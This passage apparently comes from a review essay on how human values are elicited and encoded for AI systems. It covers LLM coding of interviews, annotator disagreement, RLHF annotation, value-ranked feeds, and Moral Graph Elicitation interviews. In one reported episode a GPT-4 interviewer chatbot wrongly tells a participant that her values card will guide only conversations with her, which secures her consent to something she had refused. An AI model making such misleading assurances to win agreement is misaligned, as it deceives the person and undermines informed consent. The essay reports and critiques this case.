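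Interviews contain much more of what makes fieldwork valuable than posts or arguments do, but experts take a long time to code them, so it would matter a lot if language models could do it. Kostina et al. tested this on two-hour interviews with twelve people in China about their hopes, anxieties and family problems. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently picked the most prominent of 58 specific values in each English transcript. The researchers then grouped the 58 values into Schwartz's ten broader values and used a majority vote to find each person's top three. The experts' alpha was 0.389, which means that even specialists with two hours of material disagreed about 60% as often as they would have if their labels had been shuffled.

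Four openly available language models did the same task with four different prompts, once with the whole transcript and once with the transcript split into parts. The researchers compared each expert's judgement with the combined judgement of the other five to estimate how well a person would do.

| | Naming the right values (F1, %) | Getting the order right (rank-biased overlap, %) |
|---|---|---|
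| Individual experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 24.9 | 17.9 |

When both lists contain three values, F1 is the share that match. On average, an expert matched her colleagues on about 1.75 of the three values, and Qwen3 matched the experts on 1.7. Picking three of the ten values at random would match 0.9 on average, an F1 of 30%, so the DeepSeek model did worse than guessing. Rank-biased overlap gives extra weight to the top of the list, and even the best model scored well below the experts on this measure. A model could therefore find roughly the right values in an interview but misjudge which one mattered most to the speaker, which designers often need to know.

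Kostina et al. also compared the models' uncertainty about each value with the experts'. They measured the experts' uncertainty by how much the six differed over each value, and a model's by how much its answers changed from one prompt to another. If the two matched, a researcher could have a model code a thousand interviews and then read only the passages where its answers varied. The match was weak, with a correlation of 0.46 for Qwen3 and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the others. Llama and Qwen3 also varied less than the experts did, which the researchers take as a sign of overconfidence. The DeepSeek model varied about as much as the experts but over different values.

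Combining three models by majority vote raised F1 by 9.5 points over the average of the individual models, which the DeepSeek model lowers. The combined score, about 55.5%, was still slightly below Qwen3's score alone. The score for ordering the values rose to about 40%, which is better than any single model's but below the experts'. A vote can't remove an error that the models share, and all four assigned security much more often than the experts did. Kostina et al. leave open whether this is a bias from training or something in the interviews that the experts overlooked.

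These scores are rough because the study used only twelve interviews. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and far stronger ones now exist, so the gap in ordering may already be smaller. The experts also often disagreed about the answer, which a better model would not fix. Even perfect labelling would reduce two hours of conversation to three words, and the study tests only whether models can produce those labels, not whether the labels preserve what was worth knowing in the interview.

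### Labels from the people who hold the values

Han and colleagues avoid relying on outside readers to judge which values a text expresses. For *Value Portrait*, they took 104 questions from advice columns, Reddit and conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. About 46 people rated each of the 520 answers by how similar it was to their own thoughts, and these raters also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers linked an answer to a value if its ratings correlated with the raters' scores for that value at above 0.3 or below −0.3.

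This method gives some surprising results. One answer suggests that a lonely man get back in touch with family and old friends. People who scored high on benevolence, Schwartz's value of caring for the people one is close to, tended to find this answer less like their own thoughts (a correlation of −0.34), while people who scored high on achievement tended to find it more so (0.49). Most annotators would probably label the same answer as benevolence. Another answer, which describes love as emotional connection and dedication, correlated positively with power and negatively with benevolence.

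Some of these results are probably flukes, though others may reflect something about values that annotators can't see. With 520 answers and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations to check. With 46 raters, about 4% of them, or more than 200, would pass the threshold even if ratings and values were unrelated. Han and colleagues found 549, so the method does pick up something real, but as many as two in five of its links could be due to chance.

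The same arithmetic weakens their finding that the labels in two older datasets rarely matched people's questionnaire scores. About 40 people rated each text, and of the 20 texts from each dataset, only nine in the first and eleven in the second correlated clearly with any value. Each text had ten values it could correlate with, so chance alone would produce about eight such texts in twenty. The test was therefore too weak to show that the labels were wrong, though it could be quite informative with several hundred raters per text.

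### Error or information

Researchers who merge labels into one ground truth treat disagreement mainly as error. This is reasonable when annotators spend three seconds on each question, and some of Epstein and colleagues' own results support it. People agreed more with the average of several raters than with any one of them, as expected if each rating is partly noise. A model that had learned only the consensus also predicted individuals' ratings better than other individuals' ratings did. Kim and colleagues apply the same approach to language models, letting seven models vote on how to categorise a text and asking a person to decide only if the vote is too close.

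Epstein and colleagues take the opposite view, *perspectivism*, which holds that differences between annotators carry information. They point out that raters still disagreed after training, and that the differences were systematic enough for a person's own values to predict some of her labels. On this view, merging labels does harm. MACE, for instance, gives less weight both to careless annotators and to careful ones who consistently read texts differently from the rest, because it can't distinguish between them. If only a minority of annotators see humility in a post, the merged label will record none, much as pooled comparisons hid the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant.

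Which view is right depends partly on what the annotators are asked to report. Kiesel and colleagues asked about the reasons of the person making the argument, which an annotator can get wrong. However, the form asked only what the justification *might* be, so two annotators with different answers could both be right. Epstein and colleagues asked what a post reflects. A platform that wants to know how its users experience their feeds needs to measure each person's reading, which a consensus only summarizes.

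Asking people to label the same texts again a few weeks later would help separate noise from consistent differences between raters. If a rater disagrees with her own earlier labels as often as she disagrees with other people's, most of the variation is noise. If she gives the same unusual answers both times, researchers should keep them. Until someone has done this for a dataset, it makes sense to publish the individual labels along with the merged ones, because they can't be recovered from an average. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) aims to predict which texts will divide people. If this works, researchers could spend more time on those texts.

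Researchers could sometimes ask the writer which values they had in mind. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) uses a survey in which residents of a Dutch municipality divided votes among energy policies and explained their choices in writing. Annotators then labelled the values in these explanations from the list of 54. If two annotators disagree about whether a resident who wants local wind power cares more about independence or about nature, a third annotator can only break the tie. The survey could have included a question asking residents which value mattered more to them.

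## Value data in deployed systems

Most people whose judgements train a language model read a prompt and a few answers, then say which answer they prefer. Unlike the annotators who labelled arguments and posts, they never see a list of values.

### What an annotator does

AI companies publish few details of how they collect these choices, so the best descriptions come with datasets that researchers have released. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* how they built Community Alignment, a large dataset, at Meta. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

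After some training, annotators held conversations of two to four turns with a language model. At every turn, they saw four answers and picked the one they liked best. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing. One praised an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that each child develops at their own pace.

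Few annotators get to explain themselves like this. Zhang and colleagues compare their dataset with two earlier ones: Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, a 2024 project with participants from 75 countries.

| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
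| Separate records for each annotator | no | yes | yes |
| Written reasons | none | about whole conversations | for 44% of comparisons |

By these figures, Anthropic's annotators averaged almost 1,500 comparisons each. But the records don't show who made which choice, so nobody can tell whether a particular annotator always preferred blunt answers, or, because only one person judged each prompt, whether a second would have disagreed.

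Even the fuller records leave out much of the annotator's judgment. If she picks one answer from four, the record shows that she preferred it to the other three, but not how those three compare with one another or how close the decision was. The value behind her choice appears only if she mentions it in her explanation.

Developers also differ in what they tell annotators to look for. Smart and colleagues found a paper whose criteria included being concise, humorous, sycophantic and uplifting, which are mostly matters of style. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions involved in collecting annotations and reports that existing projects make them very differently. One decision is whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. This makes sense if their job is to apply the company's guidelines, but if the company wants to learn what people value, it may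 be removing the people it could learn most from.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, much as Slovic did, that people often answer questions without having a settled opinion. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some close votes would change whichever annotators were removed, but the researchers also found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, so it doesn't cancel out. It is less clear whether developers should discard these annotators, since the nursing-home resident who refused a camera and later accepted one would also look inconsistent to anyone who didn't know about her new drug.

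### Four versions of the same answer

An annotator's choice between answers can reflect a value only if the answers differ in how well they serve it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. One person in her position would want a reply that draws on her faith, and another would want a secular reply about how healing takes time. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious annotator has to pick one of them, so her choice gives no information about her faith.

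To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, each with answers that leaned towards opposite values and one balanced answer. Most of the prompts set traditional values against secular ones, or security against self-expression. In every country, people chose answers from both sides. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

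The comparison probably exaggerates how much people vary. Each person's score rests on only about seven choices for each pair of opposite values, so some people would land on one side or the other by luck. Luck affects the models' scores less because each is averaged over twenty rounds of answers, and it can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They also tested whether models could learn a chosen value from each kind of set. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets hardly changed, while those fine-tuned on the varied sets beat the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the tests show that varied answers make a value easier to learn, but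 not that people would like the resulting model.

### Written principles and model feedback

A language model can supply the comparisons instead of a person. The developer writes a principle, shows the model two answers, and asks which one fits the principle better. The developer then trains on the model's choice as if a person had made it.

Recent documents show that leading companies use both people and models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that later training stages aimed to align the model's behaviour with the values in a written constitution. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from the company's earlier models, conversations with users (subject to their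 privacy settings), and material created by vendors and experienced professionals. The summary doesn't mention preference labels. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. So written principles and model-generated data have become central, but at Anthropic at least they haven't fully replaced human choices.

Smart and colleagues found a similar shift in research papers. Some papers justified replacing people with models on the grounds that people are slow, expensive or unreliable about their own preferences. Experiments on preference reversals give some support to the last reason. However, a model's consistent answer is not necessarily the one an inconsistent person would reach after more thought.

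A written constitution states the value that a comparison leaves out, but not what that value requires in each case, so a model has to work that out. This is the bridging task that Maio and colleagues described, and models now do some of it in place of annotators.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o agreed with hand labels 86% of the time about which of two answers was more traditional or more secular, and 78% of the time for security and self-expression. These results give some idea of how well a model can recognise values it has been told to look for. They give little idea of how well it can decide how much privacy an elderly person should give up for safety, which is a harder task.

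### The 2024 critique and current practice

Arzberger and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF is badly suited to situated values, which vary in how people interpret them, how people act on them and how much weight they carry. They use hate speech to illustrate all three. Some people would call it hate speech to say that immigrants are to blame for all our problems, while others would call it a political opinion. People can express hatred through a slur or through a polite remark that certain people don't belong. They also disagree about how much hateful speech to tolerate for the sake of free speech. An annotator who rejects an answer about immigration could be acting on any of these differences.

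Their first criticism concerns who the annotators are. About half of the annotators in OpenAI's early work were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. At Anthropic, 68% were white. Public datasets have since improved, and Community Alignment includes 2,215 annotators in groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Anthropic and OpenAI don't give their annotators' backgrounds in their recent documents, so the criticism is hard to check for their newer systems, where it is most important.

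Arzberger and colleagues also want annotators from a variety of situations, which is harder to achieve. A demographically balanced sample might include nobody who has had to choose a nursing home for a parent. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, which is another reason not to rely on demographics alone.

The second criticism is that the task itself is too crude. It collects one overall judgement, does not help annotators work out what they value, and usually records neither their reasons nor their situation. In one example, an annotator under acute stress asks a model for advice and prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one because she needs sympathy that day. The system learns to favour sympathetic answers, and may then give them to people who need practical advice.

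This is still a fair description of an ordinary comparison. Community Alignment's written explanations partly address the problem, and annotators who write their own prompts can describe their situation if they think to. Arzberger and colleagues cite evidence that asking for reasons also makes annotations more reliable, because it forces people to reflect. Wilson and colleagues' experiments on giving reasons are grounds for some caution about that claim.

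Annotation quality is also hard to check. A common method is to include test questions with known answers, but this works poorly if people can reasonably disagree. Arzberger and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among similar annotators instead, although someone then has to decide what makes two annotators similar.

Their third criticism is that a single reward model can't represent people who disagree. They report that annotators in well-known RLHF projects agreed on between 63% and 77% of comparisons. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so chance-corrected agreement was about 0.26 to 0.54. Annotators who labelled the values behind arguments reached 0.49, so choosing between two answers does not seem to produce much more agreement than naming values does.

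Research has supported this charge. Notably, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled comparisons can rank answers in the wrong order. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes pooling everyone's judgements into one reward as the usual practice, although it cites several proposals for treating groups separately. Arzberger and colleagues add that people should be able to inspect which values a reward model has learned. Anyone can read a constitution, but they can't tell from the text how a model will apply it.

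One proposal is for systems to keep learning about values after release by asking users about their situations. A system could then adapt to each user, or look for answers that people with different values can all accept. Adapting to each user risks showing people only what they already agree with, while the search for common ground may fail on the questions that divide people most.

### How researchers describe values

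In a review published in August 2026, Smart and colleagues examined the research behind these systems. They started with four papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with aligning AI with values. They wrote thirteen questions about each paper, such as whether it treats values as fixed or changing. Most questions had two possible answers, plus "not applicable" for unclear cases. Two of the five reviewers read each paper, and they discussed many but not all of their disagreements.

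Only 29 of the papers reported how many people had rated the models' answers. The number was usually below 100, though one project had 13,000 raters. The 115 annotators who labeled Anthropic's early dataset are therefore fairly typical. A group that small can't represent many ways of life, even if it produces a huge number of comparisons.

The review also reports that 77% of the papers with human raters didn't state how many raters they had. This is inconsistent with the figure of 29 papers that did, because 29 is 23% of 126, and the review covered fewer than 126 papers. The percentage may count each reviewer's answer separately. Agreement between reviewers on this question was barely above chance.

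Smart and colleagues also found that only 3% of the papers, or about three, gave "thick" descriptions of values, which keep a value connected to the lives and society of the people who hold it. This use of "thick" is closer to that of anthropologists than to that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Smart and colleagues classed 66% of the papers' descriptions as "thin", meaning that the descriptions treated values purely as a means of evaluating or calculating.

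The 3% is a rough estimate, because the reviewers agreed on this question only 53% of the time. The true figure could easily be several times higher, though it would still be small. A paper about a training algorithm also may not need much lived context, since an algorithm can be useful whatever preferences it learns from, just as a paper on voting rules doesn't have to describe the voters. The omission matters more when a paper claims to have aligned a model with human values, and 91% of the papers didn't identify a specific group of people whose values were meant.

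In one of the four starting papers, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

### Nineteen sliders

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to click on, share or like them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative in which people say directly which values they want to see, using their own feeds from X. No platform has adopted this approach.

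Their interface has nineteen sliders, one for each value on Schwartz's longer list. Each slider runs from −1 (show me less of this) to 1 (show me more), in steps of 0.25. GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The system multiplies each score by the matching slider setting and adds up the results:

$$\text{score of a post} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_{19} v_{19}$$

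Here *w* is a slider setting and *v* is GPT-4o's score for that value. Posts with higher totals appear first, and tied posts stay in the platform's original order.

Suppose a woman sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and achievement to −0.5, and leaves everything else at 0. Three posts might then score as follows:

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour collects food for a family | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
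| A cousin shares their grandmother's holiday recipe | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| A friend raises a record sum for a hospital | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The friend's post expresses caring most strongly, but it ranks last because the friend also achieved something. The woman may have wanted fewer posts boasting about promotions, but she might be sorry to miss this one. The total doesn't show that two of her settings pulled in opposite directions.

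Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that letting people set each slider independently masked some of the conflicts between values. A user can turn both tradition and independent thought all the way up, even though Schwartz's theory treats them as opposed, without having to say which matters more to her. If she sets every slider to 0.5 and later moves them all to 1, her feed won't change, because every post's total doubles and the order stays the same. She also can't ask for a combination that depends on the setting, such as caring and the security of society but only in political posts. The researchers suggest that people could express such wishes in ordinary language, perhaps in an interview.

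GPT-4o gives a 0 both to posts that attack a value and to posts unrelated to it, so a slider also treats them the same. Someone who turns down the tradition slider will see fewer posts in favour of tradition, but not more posts against it.

### Whether people recognised their feeds

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-item value questionnaire. The system then ranked their feeds by one of their top four values at a time. Each person saw this feed beside X's own version, without labels, and said which contained more of the value. They chose correctly 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 90% of the time for caring but only 47% for respect (avoiding upsetting or harming others), although the figure for respect comes from just 17 trials.

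In the second experiment, 250 people used the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. If people guess whenever they can't tell, they really recognised the feed in about 45% and 23% of trials, respectively. The planned analysis found no clear decline as people moved more sliders. The gap between one slider and several comes from a later, exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

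Even these results may overstate how well the system works. Ranking by values brings more posts about values of all kinds to the top, so a participant could pick out the re-ranked feed because it looked more earnest, without recognising her own settings in it. The researchers compared each feed with X's version and, as a check, with a randomly shuffled one. A harder test would compare it with a feed ranked by another participant's values.

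Some of the failures probably come from the labels. GPT-4o's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were. But Epstein and colleagues found that individuals often see different values in the same post, so a feed can match the average reader's idea of caring without looking caring to the person who asked for it.

Participants in the 19-slider group mostly chose settings in line with their questionnaire answers, though the match was moderate (an average correlation of 0.39). They had filled in the questionnaire just beforehand, which may have raised the correlation. A perfect match wouldn't be desirable, because someone can care a lot about her personal safety without wanting to read about burglaries.

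These experiments are some of the best evidence so far on the slider that a participant in Arzberger and colleagues' workshops proposed for trading values against each other. People can use such controls and can sometimes see the effect. But the experiments took place in a single session, so they don't show whether anyone would choose the same settings a month later.

### Values in everyday errands

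Everyday requests to an assistant, such as ordering a battery, can involve values even though the user probably doesn't think of them that way. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering et al., 2025) compared how 100 Americans and six language models completed 30 such tasks, with 100 runs per model. On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. For example, 76% of people chose a $50 fruit basket from a farmers' market over a $45 one from a chain store. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the farmers' market, and the other five models hardly ever did.

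The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the particular results are out of date. A model can also differ significantly from people without choosing badly. All six always paid extra to buy the battery from a shop that doesn't sell customers' data. Most people (70%) did too, but the models differed from the group because they never varied.

Matching the group's percentages wouldn't solve the problem either. Arunasalam and colleagues point out that if 60% of people would buy the greener product, an assistant shouldn't buy it for a random 60% of its users. It needs information about which users care, which the models in the study rarely requested.

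### What a useful assistant tests

Crude labels have still helped to produce assistants that many people find useful. ChatGPT, for example, is one of the world's most visited websites. Arzberger and colleagues concede that simple measures, such as YouTube's thumbs up and thumbs down, have been a good compromise between effectiveness and feasibility for learning what people like. A developer could fairly ask what longer interviews would add.

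The cost of respondents' time doesn't rule out interviewing them. At the rates Zhang and colleagues paid, an hour with each of their 3,603 annotators would cost between about $100,000 and $325,000. Hiring interviewers and turning the transcripts into something a model can learn from would add to that. But a developer needs some reason to think that the current labels miss something, and popularity is a poor guide to whether they do.

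A model's popularity is evidence mainly about values that most users share and can check while reading an answer, such as clarity, politeness and relevance. If training had got these badly wrong, many users would have left. Even for these values, the success isn't due to the labels alone, because RLHF is only one part of training.

User feedback is a much weaker test of values that divide people than of values they share. A grieving religious user may be satisfied with a kind, secular reply because she never sees the one she would have preferred. Users also can't object to a choice they don't notice, such as an assistant's decision to book the cheapest flight without mentioning one with lower emissions. The people whose values are at stake may not be users at all, like the patients whom designers of medical record systems overlooked.

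Feeds ranked by engagement are popular too, but when people in the 19-slider group set their own values, the resulting order had almost no correlation with the platform's (0.06 on average). That alone doesn't show that the platform serves them badly, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people which feed matched their settings, not which one they would rather read. They recommend a longer study of whether and when people would choose the value-ranked feed over the usual one.

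## Interviews conducted by language models

Several research teams have used a language model both to interview people about their values and to summarise their answers. Respondents can read their summaries and ask for changes before they leave, which people in laddering studies rarely get to do.

### Values as things people attend to

The most developed of these methods is Moral Graph Elicitation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose it as a way to decide how a language model should behave. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses in making choices and that is not merely instrumental. Suppose a woman is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend. She needs one that is open, and she wants one where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value,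 because it concerns something she cherishes.

In the interview, a language model asks a person what she pays attention to when she makes a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues call the things she lists *attentional policies*. They drop the ones that are merely useful and treat the rest as one value if she often uses them together in the same kind of situation. A *values card* shows the remaining policies with a title and a short summary.

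The list is more specific than the name of a value could be. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that people might all call "honesty". The first is about noticing the limits of the evidence for a claim, the second about choosing words that the listener won't misread, and the third about bodily sensations that show whether the speaker means what she says. An annotator would probably give all three the same label. Laddering ends at an abstract word such as "self-esteem", whereas this interview starts with an opinion and works down to what the person looks for.

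### From a slogan to a card

The researchers tried the method on 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and said what the answer should consider. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. Another came from a parent who wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used on January 6th.

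A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. It usually began by asking what she paid attention to when making such choices. If she answered with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. If she got stuck, it could ask for a personal story, or ask whom she admired and what that person would pay attention to. Once it had enough material, it checked that the things she had named mattered to her for their own sake, and a second prompt turned them into a card.

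The paper prints one of these interviews in full. A language model had rated this participant's first answer to the abortion question the most ideological of all. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she quoted a commandment. It asked again, and she said she had once thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she was at college and more concerned about herself, and would have had an abortion. She remembered being scared and not fully considering the outcome. Since then, her faith had matured and she had changed her mind.

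The chatbot then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in almost the same words. According to the card it showed her, called "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It should attend to situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

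The card contains very little of her story. It leaves out the sanctity of life, her fear and her concern for how others would feel, and it mentions loyalty and blessing, which she never did. Those words may have come from someone else. Before showing anyone a new card, the system looked for an existing one that seemed to express the same value and, if it found one, showed that instead. About 485 people reached a card, but the final graph contained only 85 values, so roughly 400 people must have received a card that began in someone else's interview.

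The woman accepted the card only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. When it told her again that the card was about its conversations with her, she agreed, but only for fellow Christians, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

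The chatbot was wrong, because her card went into a graph meant for everyone. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the trial from the organisation behind it, describes the goal as one model that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people of different cultures. She had agreed to something else, and her condition doesn't appear on the card. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because the card is much less ideological than her first message. The interview shows that a participant's approval can mean less than it seems to, though it can't show how often this happened because it was the hardest case by their own measure.

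### Which card is wiser

The cards don't specify what a model should do when they conflict, so the method also collects judgements about which of two cards is wiser in a given context. The paper defines a second card as wiser than a first if someone who learns to choose by the second no longer needs the first. The second card might clarify what was important about the first, or balance it against something else that matters.

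Since few people could answer that in the abstract, GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one card to the other. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the pair becomes a link in the *moral graph*. A link has three parts, illustrated here with material from the abortion question:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | When advising someone in distress |
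| Card 1 | Religious Adherence |
| Card 2, the wiser one | Faith-anchored personal growth |

The context and both cards come from the trial, but other cards may lie between these two in the graph. The second card was the winning card in the part of the graph about religion. Under this card, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. The woman who began by calling abortion murder might see the card as a wiser version of her view, or as the opposite of what she had said.

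To find the best card for a context, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A card gets a high score if people think it is wiser than other cards with high scores. A vote for card A over card B therefore also raises card C's score if other people think C is wiser than A.

The stories are the weakest part of the method, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one example, someone who wants to instil discipline realises that their real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a more powerful way to achieve it. It would be just as easy to write the opposite story, about a parent who relies on curiosity until her son has abandoned five projects. If participants approved of that story too, we would learn little about discipline and curiosity from their approval of the first.

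Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and that they don't know by how much. Giving half the participants the reverse story would be an easy way to find out. Until someone does that, the graph's coherence is also hard to interpret. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. But if GPT-4 tended to propose moves in a consistent direction, participants who said yes to everything would also produce an orderly graph.

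### What the participants thought

The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long as a typical laddering interview, and 97% of participants reached a card. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first message was highly ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. When participants saw where their card had ended up in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. (An appendix describes this 89% as people who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than the question supports.)

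The researchers also ran two ordinary online consultations with 300 people each, in which participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every survey question they compared. This is good evidence that people prefer being interviewed to voting on short statements.

Participants saw some cards written for their own question and some written for the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. That may be right, especially since the system had picked out cards that resembled the participant's own. But the cards may also be so agreeable that the question hardly matters, which would be a problem for a format designed to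 capture context.

The paper also reports that expertise rose to the top of the graph. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but it came from only 22% of those conversations, or about 13. The woman who once expected to have an abortion seems to count as an expert by the same test, yet her card described a different value.

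### From value data to a model's answers

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, but they explained how to do it. A developer could look up the winning card for each context, then have people or a language model rate answers by how well they follow that card. The team said they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph. A proposal on the funding site Manifund promised a dataset, a trained model and an academic paper from this work in about six months.

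The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a small open model that marks the parts of its answers inspired by a value and names the consideration behind each. It has no accompanying paper, and its training data were synthetic. To produce them, a language model reasoned about each invented user's situation and worked out what to attend to. The data used the format of the cards but not the interviews. Nobody seems to have published a model trained on what the 500 Americans said.

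There is better evidence that a model can use value data when the data come from questionnaires. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from a person's answers to the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. When she asks for advice, a language model marks each of the nineteen Schwartz values as central to her question (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The system multiplies this relevance *r* by her own score *u* for the value, measured from her average:

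$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

It then tells the model to reflect the two values with the highest products. Suppose the nursing-home resident asks about a camera, and her scores are +1 for independent action and +0.4 for personal security. If only these two values are central to the question, the system selects them. It would still select them after her new drug made her unsteady, because neither her scores nor the subject of the question would have changed.

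Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method on 152 real profiles and a large set of invented dilemmas. A language model rated the values each answer expressed. Without personalisation, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.13 with the user's values. Naming the two selected values in the prompt raised the correlation to 0.37, and fine-tuning the model for them as well raised it to 0.52. Supplying the whole profile gave a correlation of only 0.29, and supplying the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity made almost no difference.

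Human readers saw a smaller difference in a separate study, in which 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The target values averaged 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in personalised ones, a rise of 0.19 before rounding (p = .031). Irrelevant values averaged 3.23, so the rise was about a sixth of the existing gap between target and irrelevant values. Ratings for the other values barely changed, which suggests that the method mainly affects the values it targets.

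This test covered only prompting, and the fine-tuned versions may have a stronger effect. Readers judged only what the answers expressed, so the study doesn't show that anyone got advice that suited them better. All the methods worked least well for people who most value things like power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the caring, cautious answers that models give by default.

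### Values inferred from small talk

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether a model could work out someone's values without asking about them. Twenty people in their twenties chatted over several weeks with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to act like a curious friend. They sent it an average of 159 messages each, about chores, exams, games and relationships. They also completed the 57-item questionnaire themselves. A language model then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer.

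The model gave the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and an answer within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match the person's answer one time in six and be within one point at most half the time. The model's value scores correlated with the participants' at about 0.58.

These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because people share many priorities. On independent thinking, the model came within one point about 75% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was 0.01. Presumably nearly everyone said they valued it, so the model could do well without any information about the individual. Corrected agreement averaged about 0.25 across all nineteen values.

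The model's explanations show some of its mistakes. It inferred that one man cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It gave a woman the highest score for wanting to avoid being shamed because she had written that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. A stronger model might avoid these errors, but it would still have to guess about subjects that never came up.

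Participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from a questionnaire they had filled in and one from the model, and 15 of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart fitted them better. Some of the other five had good reasons for preferring the model's. One realised she had misread several questions, and another said she tends to choose answers in the middle of the scale. By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies building such profiles.

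One man had given the security and stability of his country a 5. The model gave it a 2, explaining that he didn't really think about it, though the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he decided it was true.

### Whether people are only agreeing

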